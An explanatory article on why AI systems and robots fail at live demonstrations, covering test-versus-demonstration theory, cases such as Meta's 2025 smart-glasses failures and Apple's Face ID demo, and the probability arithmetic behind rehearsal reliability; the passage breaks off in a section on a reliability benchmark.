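# Why AI systems fail at demonstrations, trade shows and product launches

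## What a demonstration is and how it differs from a test

Makers of robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems show their work to the public at trade shows, conferences, festivals and product launches. Sometimes a robot falls over or a voice assistant stops responding, even though the engineers had usually seen the same system work beforehand, often many times. Explaining these failures requires distinguishing tests from demonstrations, which look much the same to an audience. A test is run to find out whether a system works, while a demonstration is run to convince an audience that it does. The distinction is older than AI, and sociologists of technology refined it by studying two crashes that engineers staged in 1984, one with a train and one with an airliner.

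On 1 December 1984, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA deliberately crashed an old Boeing 720 with nobody aboard at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its tanks held kerosene with an additive that keeps spilled fuel from turning into a fine, explosive mist. Guests from airlines and manufacturers watched through binoculars from several miles away. One of them, there for Pan Am, described the morning in Air Facts Journal's *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016). A pilot on the ground flew the aircraft down by remote control. The left wing dropped and touched first, the nose swung left, and a steel post meant to slit a fuel tank destroyed an engine instead. According to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), a fireball engulfed the fuselage, and the fire took more than an hour to put out fully.

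### Purpose, audience and what counts as failure

An engineer tests a machine to learn how it performs, so a breakdown is useful if it exposes a weakness while somebody can still fix it. A test fails when nobody can trust the result, for instance because the instruments cut out. Any audience is made up of the people who will act on the result.

*PowerPoint Demonstrations* (Stark and Paravel, 2007) describes the "demo" as an audience, a device and a demonstrator who talks about the device in real time. A demonstration needs outsiders, who may be customers, investors, reporters or regulators, and it fails if they leave unconvinced, even if the machine works perfectly. In 1995 the software company SunSoft built a demonstration of NEO, a system for assembling business programs out of reusable parts. Wagner and Capucciati, who worked on the demonstration's design, recall in *Demo or Die* (1996)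 that in the first version the presenter made the crucial change in a dialog box, so fast that very few people in the hall realised anything had changed. In the second version, the presenter dragged an icon across the screen.

A product launch is a commercial event at which a company announces a product and often opens it to customers within hours. It may include demonstrations, but its purpose is to get people to buy and use the product. A launch can fail even after a flawless demonstration, once the audience starts using the product and tries things that nobody tried on stage.

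One event can be both a demonstration and a test. At Edwards the agencies wanted to show that the fuel worked, but they also loaded the cabin with instrumented dummies, new seats and flight recorders to learn how these would fare. Hayduk (1986), at NASA, called the fuel demonstration a setback in *Full-Scale Transport controlled Impact Demonstration*, but the test partly succeeded, since 97 percent of the sensors on the structure, seats and dummies were live at impact. People sometimes also relabel an event afterwards, excusing a misstep by saying that it "was just a test", as Marres and Stark (2020) point out in *Put to the Test*.

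### What the two crashes showed

In 1988, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from public displays, using the train and the airliner as cases. In his sense of the word, an experiment has an open outcome, and the small group of specialists who argue over it (the "core set") may disagree even about whether the experiment was run properly. In a display, the people in charge already know the outcome, or believe they do, and repeat it for others to see. The audience doesn't see the specialists' argument. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to mean that a technical dispute looks simpler from further away.

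The train crash was such a display. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, which many people did not trust. On 17 July 1984, at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, the Board sent a driverless train into one at 100 miles per hour. The 140-ton locomotive pulled three passenger cars (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test*, 2020). More than 300 invited reporters and photographers attended. The flask lost almost none of its internal pressure. The Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, then told the cameras that if this did not persuade the doubters, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002) open their account in *Crash!* with this remark.

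Viewers had seen one flask survive one kind of collision, but not a long fire or a fall from a high bridge onto rock. A single crash also could not show how likely any of these accidents was. The engineers studied those questions separately in a four-year programme of model tests, calculations and route surveys, reviewed in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007). They estimated that an accident as severe as the staged one would happen about once in 75,000 years.

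In March 1984, four months before the crash, engineers in the same programme had dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto a hard anvil, as international regulations required. The peak force in the train crash was 29 million newtons, about 40 percent of the 75 million in the drop. By this measure, the crash that hundreds of millions of people watched on television was gentler on the flask than a drop test that drew far less attention. The crash was still informative for specialists with access to the force readings, since it suggested that the regulatory drop was harsher than a very bad real accident. Television viewers saw a locomotive fly apart but had no way to make that comparison. The crash did not end the argument either, and the magazine Discover notes that opponents of nuclear power still object to the fuel.

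The display at Edwards went wrong, which made the specialists' argument relevant again. The plan required the aircraft to land on its belly, pointing straight ahead, so that steel posts would open the wing tanks and leave the fuselage whole. A few weeks earlier a review committee had recommended looser landing tolerances to make the remote pilot's task easier, but the aircraft missed even those. The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) states that the first engine touched the ground 410 feet short of the target, with the nose 13 degrees off to the left, against a permitted error of one degree.

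The FAA and NASA disagreed about what the fire showed about the fuel. The FAA held that the wrecked engine had put an intense source of ignition exactly where the fuel was pouring out, before the additive could do much. It credited the additive with making the outside fire die down within nine seconds. It attributed the later cabin fire to burning fuel that entered through holes cut by the posts, not to a failure of the additive. Hayduk likewise described the crash as much more severe than planned and generally considered unrepresentative of the accidents the fuel was meant for. But in its 2009 account, NASA called the fuel ineffective in reducing the spread or intensity of fire. The FAA dropped its plan to make airlines use the fuel.

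The FAA's explanation is specific, and film of the slide supports part of it. But the FAA had backed the fuel, and real airliners do not always crash straight. The agency conceded that the additive is not enough in some conditions, and it set out to find from past accident reports how many survivable crashes had resembled this one. The count mattered because without it nobody could say whether Edwards had been an unfair trial or a fair one with an unwelcome result. Collins and Pinch call this kind of circle the "experimenter's regress": to know whether a test was run properly, one must already know the correct outcome.

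### The step from test to use

Trevor Pinch, Collins's co-author, argued in 1993 that tests play the same role in technology as experiments do in science. A tester wants to know how a machine will perform in use, and reasons that it worked in the test, that use will resemble the test in the respects that matter, and that it will therefore work in use. This conclusion depends mainly on the second premise, which the test cannot establish, so someone has to judge which differences between the test and use matter.

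In 1989, Donald MacKenzie examined how American engineers estimated the accuracy of their intercontinental missiles. They fired the missiles from California at the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, a route on which no one could test them. MacKenzie observed that people still accept most test results as fact, and that neither "logic" nor "reality" is enough to explain why. The rest of the explanation is that accredited practitioners share conventions about what counts as an adequate test.

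Marres and Stark find this account dated in one respect. MacKenzie set out to explain why people trust expert testing, and today many people openly do not. Marres and Stark add that much testing has moved from dedicated sites to streets, hospitals and online platforms, where it changes the setting it is meant to measure. A company that releases an unfinished chatbot to everyone at once is doing something similar. This criticism does not undermine Pinch's point about resemblance. If anything, an outsider who does not share the engineers' conventions has more reason to ask which differences they decided to ignore.

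The kerosene programme shows how the second premise can fail even after a lot of work. Small-scale ground tests had indicated that the additive would reduce fires, and the remote pilot had practised 69 approaches over 14 flights with safety pilots on board. Neither the tests nor the flights reproduced a sideways slide with a shattered engine. Hayduk lists several surprises, including airflow over the wings and fuselage in conditions where nobody had tried the fuel.

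### Demonstration as acted-out use

Most demonstrations of information technology do less than a crash, which at least subjects the machine to what it has to survive. Wally Smith, who studied these demonstrations in the 2000s, called them a "theatre of use", in which the demonstrator acts out how somebody might work with the system. Perriam (2018), in *Theatres of Failure*, explains the idea through Smith's comparison with a door-to-door vacuum-cleaner salesman. The salesman runs the machine over the carpet, perhaps over dirt he brought along. Both he and the householder understand that he is showing how a person would clean the floor, not really cleaning it.

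The audience therefore has to infer more than the engineer does. It has to judge from a staged performance how the product would work in real use, and then how it would work on its own carpets. Perriam also describes how Catelijne Coopmans, a sociologist who worked inside a medical-imaging company, saw colleagues adjust demonstrations to hide the fact that some features did not exist yet or were not good enough. The ethnography *Shifting in and out of context* follows a publicly funded research team that used theatrical techniques to make its automated video surveillance look applicable to the body funding it.

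The SunSoft designers acknowledged that their demonstration was mainly a marketing tool, not a product. It ran on the NEO technology that the company was about to announce, and its schedule followed the marketing calendar. They ran no formal usability tests on it. Most of the software was real, but they used what they called "fakery" when time ran short or when the unfinished platform was slow or lacked a function. In one scene, the presenter connects a new component to a running business system. A real user would probably have needed a development tool for that, so the team substituted a simple, realistic-looking dialog box. The script also included a failure, in which an order does not go through because the component is not yet connected. The presenter then connects it and carries on.

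The same team had skipped the usual test of whether people could use the product, but it ran special trials to check whether the back rows could see it. The conference halls used a large video projector that shifted colours unpredictably and softened the picture, so that small type became unreadable from 20 feet.

### Tested conditions, show conditions and distribution shift

The projector trials were an attempt to reduce the difference between tested conditions and show conditions. Tested conditions are the place, equipment, inputs, people and load under which someone tried a system before the event. Show conditions are the same factors at the event itself.

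Part of the gap is what machine learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and the inputs it now receives. For example, developers might test a voice assistant in a quiet meeting room, with one speaker at a time. In a hall, the microphone picks up the presenter, the presenter's echo from the loudspeakers, and some applause. The program is the same, but it has rarely or never received sound like this, so its error rate in the meeting room is no longer a good guide to its error rate in the hall.

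Show conditions can also differ from test conditions without changing the inputs. If the wireless network in the hall is overloaded, the assistant may fail on a clear recording because the recording arrives late. More training data would not help, because there is no distribution shift.

Demonstration conditions can also be easier than those of a test or ordinary use. A presenter on stage usually picks the question and knows which wording works, whereas a customer at home mumbles and changes the subject. The flask's public crash was less severe than its drop test, although the kerosene's crash was more severe than anyone had planned. A system may therefore do worse in ordinary use than a good demonstration suggests, or better than a bad one suggests.

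### Four kinds of failure

People use "failed demonstration" to mean any of four things. The first is a live breakdown, in which the system stops, falls or does something plainly wrong while people watch, as Meta's smart glasses did at the company's Connect event in 2025. The second is a wrong answer in prepared material, such as an advertisement, slide or recorded clip, that the makers had time to check. Nothing malfunctions on the day, and the fault lies with whoever approved the material. The third is injury to a person or damage to property, which can happen without a breakdown. A robot arm can hit a spectator's hand while correctly following its programmed path. The fourth is the exposure of staging, when an audience learns of an undisclosed operator or edited video, which discredits the claims made about the machine even if it ran perfectly.

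Some events fit two of these categories. The airliner at Edwards broke down live, in the sense that the remote pilot could not line it up in the last seconds. It also caused unplanned damage. Everyone meant to wreck the aircraft, but the fire destroyed ten sets of seats and left the cabin fire-safety experiments with little usable data. Similarly, a robot that topples on stage because its concealed operator lost the connection would be both a breakdown and an exposure. Such a case belongs under both headings but should be counted as one incident.

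## How a new venue changes the conditions a system was tested in

An AI system depends on many things that a new venue can disrupt. When a presenter asks smart glasses a question, a microphone picks up the voice and a radio sends the recording to an access point in the hall. A network then carries it to a distant server, where a program works out a reply. A walking robot depends on cameras, tilt sensors, a program that steers the joints, a battery, and a floor to push against.

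### Radio traffic

Crowded airwaves affect the link between a device and the nearest access point. In June 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, introduced the iPhone 4 at a developers' conference in San Francisco. He tried to open the New York Times website on the new phone and an older one to compare their screens, but the page would not load. According to PhoneArena's *Jobs attempt to compare iPhone screens affected by clogged Wi-Fi network*, he switched to backup phones, and they failed too. Jobs later said there were 570 Wi-Fi base stations in the auditorium. He asked people to switch theirs off and put their laptops on the floor, but many refused, AppleInsider reported.

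Many people in the audience had brought pocket-sized routers, which turn a mobile-phone connection into a small private Wi-Fi network, because they expected the hall's public network to be overloaded. According to Fierce Wireless's summary of *Five Hundred Wi-Fi Networks Walk into a Bar*, by the journalist Fleishman (2010), the trouble came from interference between hundreds of networks, not from too much traffic on one. Wi-Fi devices that share a channel wait until it is quiet before they transmit. Cult of Mac reports that Fleishman compared the situation to a packed room where hundreds of people talk at once and nobody can make out a word.

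Apple's explanation holds up fairly well. Fierce Wireless cites a separate count of more than 520 networks, close to Jobs's figure, and Fleishman did not work for Apple. A week later, Edible Apple's *Was the Wi-Fi trouble at WWDC the result of faulty iPhone 4* (2010) raised the possibility that the phone's drivers, the software that runs its radio, caused the trouble. Both explanations could be true, since a phone with poor drivers would perform worse in a crowded room. The backup phones don't show which is right, because they were in the same room and, if they were also iPhone 4s, probably ran the same drivers. Either way, this was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components at once, including the backup.

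Radio interference is also a convenient excuse, because spectators can rarely check whether it caused a failure. In April 2026, a humanoid robot pulled a student into an unplanned hug during a performance at a university in Xi'an, China. Its supplier said interference from drones flying at the venue may have been the cause. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) quotes Gao Huan, an academic who thought the more likely cause was a fault in the robot's movement control or too few safety measures on site.

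### The shared network and the loudspeakers

Everyone in a hall may share the same cables and servers behind the access point, and these can run out of capacity even when the radio link is clear. The journalist Lance Ulanoff says in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg’s AI glasses live demo fails spectacularly at major tech event* that thousands of people are on the Wi-Fi at once at a keynote. He was commenting on Meta's Connect conference of September 2025, where two demonstrations of smart glasses failed in front of the audience. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Andrew Bosworth, its technology chief, both blamed the Wi-Fi. The Week's *Meta Connect 2025* (2025) quotes Bosworth as saying on stage, "This WiFi is brutal." Bosworth later withdrew that explanation and gave a separate technical cause for each failure.

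One of the two was a cooking demonstration. It featured Live AI, which lets a wearer of Ray-Ban Meta glasses hold a continuous conversation with an assistant that also receives video of whatever the wearer is looking at. Jack Mancuso, a food influencer, stood in a kitchen on Meta's campus and asked for help with a Korean-inspired steak sauce. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* and TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'* both report Bosworth's account of what happened:

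1. Before the show, Meta redirected Live AI traffic to a development server, a machine that programmers use to try out changes. The aim was to isolate the demonstration so that it would run smoothly.
2. The redirection covered everybody connected to the building's access points, not just Mancuso.
3. Mancuso said "Hey Meta, start Live AI", and the venue's loudspeakers played his voice to the audience.
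4. The phrase started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building.
5. All those sessions went to the development server at once and overwhelmed it.

"We DDoS'd ourselves," Bosworth said. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker uses many machines to flood a server with requests until nobody else can reach it. The rehearsal had gone smoothly because far fewer people in the building were wearing the glasses.

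The loudspeakers set off the wake-word detector, a small program that constantly listens for the phrase that starts the assistant. Road to VR's *Why Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Failed on Stage at Connect* calls the mistake foreseeable, since television adverts had already triggered Google and Amazon speakers in people's homes. UploadVR points out that rival assistants can restrict sensitive commands to a voice they recognise, which Meta's assistant could not do.

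But the false starts alone might have done little harm. Without the redirection, the extra sessions would have gone to the servers that handle Live AI for customers across the United States and Canada, which could probably have absorbed one roomful of glasses. The engineers' redirection kept public traffic away from the demonstration but put the audience's sessions on the same servers. Redirecting only Mancuso's glasses would have protected the demonstration from both.

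Bosworth's explanation is credible partly because it is less flattering to Meta than blaming bad Wi-Fi, since Meta's own staff had set up the redirection. But it accounts for only part of what the audience heard. The transcript in Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference* shows that Live AI began well, mentioning the soy sauce on the counter and starting to list ingredients. Mancuso interrupted to ask what he should do first, and nothing happened for five seconds. When he repeated the question, Live AI told him he had already combined the base ingredients, which he had not, and should now grate a pear. He asked again and got much the same answer.

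An overloaded server could easily cause the five-second silence, but it would not normally produce a fluent false statement, let alone the same one twice. UploadVR notes that Bosworth did not explain the repeated statement, and offers two possible explanations, both conjecture. The failing server may have sent replies stored during a rehearsal, or Meta may have partly faked the demonstration.

John Walker, a writer at the games site Kotaku, thought the failure of Meta's steak sauce demo was an ordinary language-model error. Recipes often contain phrases like "after you've combined the ingredients", and a program trained on recipes will produce such phrases even when nobody has combined anything. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Steak Sauce Demo Should Have Been Dumber* agrees, and mentions that New York Times reporters who tried the glasses for about half an hour found them just as "spotty". But UploadVR's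 writer had used Live AI and found that it worked as described.

Walker's explanation has the advantage of not requiring a special fault. But the program was receiving video and had just identified the soy sauce, so he goes too far in claiming that it had no way to detect whether the ingredients were mixed. Perhaps the overload also cut off the video, and the program answered without it. Meta's server records could probably show which explanation is right. If Walker is right, Mancuso might have heard the same wrong answer even with nobody else in the building.

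### The call that Zuckerberg could not answer

Just over ten minutes later, Zuckerberg put on a newer model, the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens and comes with a wristband that detects hand movements. Information Age reports that he sent several text messages with it. Then Bosworth called him on WhatsApp. The ringtone played, but Zuckerberg could not pick up, and three more attempts failed.

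Bosworth said that the display had gone to sleep at the very instant the notification arrived. When Zuckerberg woke the display, the option to answer did not appear. Bosworth described the cause as a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two processes running at the same time happen to reach something they share. A simplified example, which is not Meta's code, shows how such a fault could block a call:

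1. The program that handles calls checks whether the display is on, and it is.
2. Before that program can do anything else, a power-saving program turns the display off.
3. The call program sends the "answer" button to a dark display, where it is lost, and records that the button is showing.
4. The wearer wakes the display. According to the record the button is already there, so the software does not draw it again.

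If the call had come a moment earlier or later, the display would have been fully on or fully off, and the software could have handled either. Race conditions are hard to find because a tester can repeat the same actions many times without hitting the same timing. Bosworth said Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without encountering this bug, but a rare fault can easily go unseen in a hundred tests. According to UploadVR, the bug also stopped later calls from coming through properly, which would explain why trying again did not help.

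According to this explanation, the fault was in the product's software, not the venue. It could have affected a customer at home, and the product was due on sale less than two weeks later. This is a guess, but the stage may have made the failure a little more likely, because a presenter who chats to the audience while waiting for a call leaves the display idle, whereas a tester is probably looking at it. Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* reports that Bosworth called both incidents failures of the demonstration, not of the product. That description fits the overloaded server much better than the missed call. Bosworth also argued that live demonstrations do not represent real use, because customers are rarely in a room with 2,500 other radios, but this has little to do with a display going to sleep.

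### A phone that staff had handled

People at a venue can also change a device's state, meaning the settings and records left by earlier use. In September 2017, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, tried to demonstrate Face ID, which unlocks the iPhone X when its camera recognises the owner. According to AppleInsider, the phone did not unlock, even after Federighi put it to sleep and tried again. It displayed a message that his passcode was required to enable Face ID, and he switched to a backup phone.

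After examining the phone's logs, Apple told David Pogue, a technology columnist at Yahoo, that staff had handled the phone while preparing for the show without realising that it was trying to match their faces to Federighi's. After several mismatches, the phone stopped accepting faces and required the passcode, as Apple had designed it to do. MacRumors' *Apple Says Face ID Didn't Fail Onstage During iPhone X Keynote* (2017) and iMore both report this explanation, and iMore called the incident "a setup failure".

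The message on the screen supports part of this account, because it showed that the phone had suspended face recognition rather than tried and failed to recognise Federighi. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) states that Face ID works only on a phone with a passcode set up, so there was always a passcode to fall back on. But the message did not prove that the staff were the cause, because an iPhone also requires its passcode at other times, such as after a restart. Apple's explanation is reasonable, but the company had a new feature to defend, and outsiders have only its word for what was in the logs.

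The backup phone worked for Federighi because the problem was confined to one handset. In 2010, the backups had not helped Jobs because they used the same crowded airwaves as the phones they replaced. The Face ID incident also shows that preparation can cause a failure, since every person who picked up the phone and glanced at it added to the mismatches.

### Lighting and power

The room affects robots more directly than it affects phones. AIdol, a Russian humanoid robot, debuted at a technology event in Moscow on 11 November 2025. Storyboard18 reports that it walked on stage, raised its right arm to wave, and fell on its face.

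The company and the organisers gave several explanations for the robot's fall. Meduza's *Russia’s AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025) reports that the company's founder, Vladimir Vitukhin, told journalists that the robot's stereo cameras were sensitive to lighting and that the hall was dark. In Euronews' *Russia’s first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025), he says either poor lighting or a malfunction could have been the cause. The company also suggested voltage fluctuations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Looks Like It Drank Too Much Vodka*, and the organisers mentioned calibration problems.

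Poor lighting could confuse a robot. Stereo cameras measure distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side and comparing its position in each. Dark pictures are grainy and low in contrast, so the program finds fewer matching points, or matches the wrong ones, and may misjudge where the floor is. The company said it had tested AIdol on slippery floors, stones and carpets, but varying the surface would not have exposed a problem with lighting.

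However, humanoid robots generally stay upright using tilt and joint sensors, which work in the dark. AIdol fell while raising an arm, which shifts a robot's weight, so weak balance control is at least as likely a cause as the lighting. Meduza also reports that Alexey Yuzhakov, the head of Russia's National Technological Coalition, had warned earlier that the developers had invested little in the robot's ability to walk. If Yuzhakov was right, AIdol might have fallen in a well-lit laboratory too. It later stayed upright when it appeared on stage again, but it had help, so this is weak evidence for either explanation.

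The suggestion about voltage is harder to accept if it refers to the hall's electricity supply, because AIdol ran on its own 48-volt battery, according to Thubron in *Russia's first humanoid robot debuts*. A dip in the mains, for instance when powerful stage lights come on, can restart a plugged-in computer or router. The voltage inside the robot could have dropped if several motors drew a lot of current at once, but that would be a weakness in the robot that could show up in any room.

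### The floor

A legged robot stays up by pushing against the ground, and its control program depends on the ground pushing back. In July 2025, during a test rather than a public show, a company called REK suspended a Unitree H1 from a crane. REK develops remotely piloted fighting robots, and the H1 is a Chinese humanoid robot weighing 47 kilograms. The robot began to flail, and the whole apparatus crashed down near the technicians. Cix Liv of REK explained that they had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*).

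A robot's policy is a program that reads the sensors many times a second and calculates the next command for each joint. Developers usually train it in simulation, with the robot standing or walking on a surface. If the body tips forward, the policy moves the legs to push against the floor, which brings the body upright. If the robot is hanging with its feet in the air, the legs swing but the tilt remains, so the next command may be just as strong or stronger. Each swing also moves the hanging body, which gives the policy something new to correct. This is an extreme form of distribution shift, because the commands no longer change the sensor readings as they did in training.

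Nobody has independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked people to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs. His explanation still makes mechanical sense, and Ngo mentions that another H1 had thrashed about while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory that May. A robot on a stage usually has a floor under it, but a soft carpet or a ramp changes how firmly the ground pushes back and when each foot lands. This is a milder version of the same problem, and a policy that has run only on hard, level floors may respond badly to it.

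### Rehearsing in the real room

The obvious precaution is to rehearse in the actual hall, with the show's lighting and loudspeakers and as many people and devices as will be there during the show. At Connect, this would very probably have exposed the overloaded server if the people in the seats had worn Ray-Ban Metas and used the building's access points. For AIdol, a walk across the darkened stage would have directly tested Vitukhin's explanation. Apple's staff could have rehearsed in the right auditorium in 2010 and still found nothing wrong, because the audience brought the pocket routers.

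Filling a hall for a rehearsal is difficult when the product is still secret, so engineers can instead use software that sends a server as many requests as a full audience would. This shows how much traffic the server can handle, but engineers have to anticipate that traffic first. Meta's engineers would have had to realise that the audience's glasses might also send requests, and if they had, they could have changed the redirection instead of running the test.

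Ulanoff says Apple no longer presents its keynotes live and instead plays recorded videos in which it controls everything. Meta has not done the same. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta executives again demonstrated a product, an AI agent called Muse, at Connect in September 2026.

Even a full rehearsal cannot catch a change that someone makes afterwards, such as a staff member picking up Federighi's phone. It would have revealed the bug in Meta's video calls only by luck, because the bug depended on a call arriving at the wrong instant, and rehearsing with an audience would not have made that more likely.

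Parts can also break without warning. When five of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots danced on the television show *America's Got Talent*, one collapsed 37 seconds into the routine. The company said the team had run the robot more than 100 times beforehand and had checked for software problems and slippery floors. One of its engineers blamed the collapse on a rare and random hardware failure. The team had designed the dance to limit collisions if something went wrong. Hannah Rossi, backstage with the operators, had seconds to decide whether to stop the show, and she let the other four robots finish.

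## Why successful rehearsals say little about the live run

Boston Dynamics and Meta each reported doing a hundred or more trial runs before their failures in front of an audience. Basic probability theory shows that a system could still have a failure rate high enough to worry a presenter after that many runs.

One success shows that a system is capable of a task, but it takes many runs to show that the system is reliable, meaning that it succeeds nearly every time. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that robotics researchers have mostly tried to widen the range of things robots can do, and that real use also demands reliability. Presenters need reliability too because they may not get a second attempt, although the audience usually sees only one run and so learns mainly whether the system is capable of the task.

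### Scripts with many steps

Suppose a demonstration has n steps, and each works with probability p regardless of the others. The first two steps both work with probability p × p, because the second works in a fraction p of the cases where the first did. Each further step multiplies the result by p, so the whole demonstration works with probability p to the power n.

| Chance that each step works | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
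|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A ten-step script whose steps each work 95% of the time fails in about four shows out of ten. For the whole script to work 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

A short demonstration can contain more steps than the audience notices. In August 2024, Google launched new Pixel phones before a crowd of reporters and analysts, with about 100,000 people watching on YouTube. David Citron, a product director, told them that all the demonstrations were live. He photographed a poster for a Sabrina Carpenter concert and asked Google's assistant, Gemini, to check his calendar for the night she played in San Francisco. According to NBC Bay Area (2024), the first two attempts froze with an error message, and the third worked after Citron swapped phones.

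Citron asked one question, but answering it probably took at least five steps. The phone had to send the photo, and Gemini had to read the singer's name, find the date of the concert, look up that date in the calendar and write a reply. If each step worked 99% of the time, the question would still go unanswered about once in twenty attempts.

The steps of a real task are rarely independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a book on machines that act in the physical world, warns that multiplying the success rates of separate skills does not generally predict how a whole mission will go, because an error in one operation changes the situation for the next. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, saw this when simulated robot arms had to insert a key. After failing to line the key up, many of the control programs tried to insert it anyway. Agia adds that short skills can each work well alone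 and still fail in sequence, since one may leave an object where the next cannot reach it.

The formula assumes that one failed step ends the show, but a presenter can often repeat a question, which improves the odds. If every step works 95% of the time and allows one independent retry, its chance of success rises to 99.75%, and a ten-step script then works about 98% of the time instead of 60%. The gain is smaller if retries tend to fail for the same reason as the first attempt.

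### What twenty clean rehearsals can rule out

The same multiplication shows which failure rates a clean record can rule out. If a system fails in a fraction f of its runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which shrinks as f grows. Statisticians commonly rule out any f that would give the clean record less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest f they can't rule out is the one at which (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

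Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so nf is about 3 and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper.

After 20 clean rehearsals, the rule gives an upper limit of 15% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 13.9%. A team whose robot has not fallen in 20 attempts therefore still cannot exclude a fall in about one show out of seven. The true rate may be far lower, but the team cannot tell from these rehearsals whether its robot falls once in ten shows or once in a thousand.

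If Andrew Bosworth's figure of a hundred video calls was literal, the upper limit on Meta's failure rate is about 3%. A fault that affected 3% of calls would be a modest risk for one keynote, but millions of customers would run into it constantly. For the robot dancers, the risk grows with the number of robots. Even if all of the 100 or so earlier runs were clean, the limit for one robot would be about 3%. If five robots each fail 3% of the time, at least one will fail in about 14% of performances.

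The calculation also requires the engineers to count every run. Suppose they rehearse until they get 20 clean runs in a row, fixing nothing and ignoring the earlier failures. A system that fails 14% of the time will take about 140 runs on average to produce such a streak, so the streak is poor evidence that the system is any better than that. If they fix something, they have a different system, and strictly speaking the count should restart from zero.

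### When the show differs from the rehearsal

All of this assumes that f is the same in rehearsal and on stage. If it changes, the rehearsals put a limit only on its value in rehearsal. In Meta's cooking demonstration, the server may have been almost certain to work when the building was nearly empty and almost certain to fail when it was full. A thousand rehearsals without a failure would have lowered the limit to 0.3%, but only for a building with few pairs of Meta's glasses in it.

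RoboDojo shows how much a robot's performance can drop when the scene changes. In 12 of the simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues ran half the trials in the familiar scene and half with different backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. They scored each trial out of 100, with credit for partial progress. The policy that did best in the familiar scene fell from 22 points to 1.6, while another fell from 21 to 7. Someone who had watched only the familiar trials could not have told which of the two would cope better. These were simulated arms working at a table, and the changes were probably more drastic than a move from a laboratory to a well-prepared stage, so a live demonstration would not necessarily show a drop of the same size.

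A team may also learn less from repeated rehearsals than the number of runs suggests. Twenty runs on one phone and one network in one afternoon could all succeed because of something favourable about that phone, network or afternoon. The team would learn more from ten runs on each of two phones, at different times of day.

### Backups that fail together

Presenters keep a spare phone because two phones should rarely fail at once. If each phone fails in 5% of shows and the failures are independent, both fail in one show in 400 (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

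Now suppose both phones rely on the same server, which is down 3% of the time, and each phone's own faults account for the rest of its 5% failure rate. Both phones fail whenever the server is down. Adding the small chance that they break separately brings the risk of both failing to about 3.04%, twelve times the figure for independent phones. Adding more phones would not bring the risk below 3%, because every phone needs the server. Even if the server is down only 0.5% of the time, and each phone still fails 5% of the time overall, both fail in about 0.7% of shows, nearly three times the independent figure.

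Retrying on the same phone protects a demonstration less than switching phones, because the second attempt shares nearly everything with the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a phone has a 2% chance of a lasting fault that blocks every attempt, and that a healthy phone fails 5% of the time by chance. The probability of a lasting fault is then 29% after one failure and 89% after two in a row, because a healthy phone would rarely fail twice. On these numbers, it was reasonable for Citron to retry once and switch to the other phone after the second failure.

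Citron's first phone was a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, according to Wccftech. The success on the second phone suggests a fault in the first one or its connection, although a problem on Google's servers could also have cleared up in the meantime. Zuckerberg's missed call is a clearer case of dependent attempts. If each of his four attempts had an independent 3% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be less than one in a million. But as UploadVR reported, the first fault blocked the later calls, so the four failures count as little more than one.

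Switching to a different AI model may not help either, because it may fail on the same questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the same simple questions, and the models tended to fail on the same ones. On one question about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 failed. A presenter whose model failed that question would probably have got another wrong answer from a rival company's model.

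A backup also has to take over in time. A frozen phone is obvious, but a robot may drift off course for a while before it visibly fails. Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks for this in two ways. It tests whether the robot's successive plans contradict each other, a sign of erratic movement, and it uses a model that can interpret video to assess whether the robot is making progress on its task. Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures in simulated and real robots without being shown any failures beforehand.

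### How consistent current systems are

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed their benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) to measure reliability. Its 544 questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Most people can answer a question in about a minute. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Every model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated how often a single try was right, and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions in a group four times.

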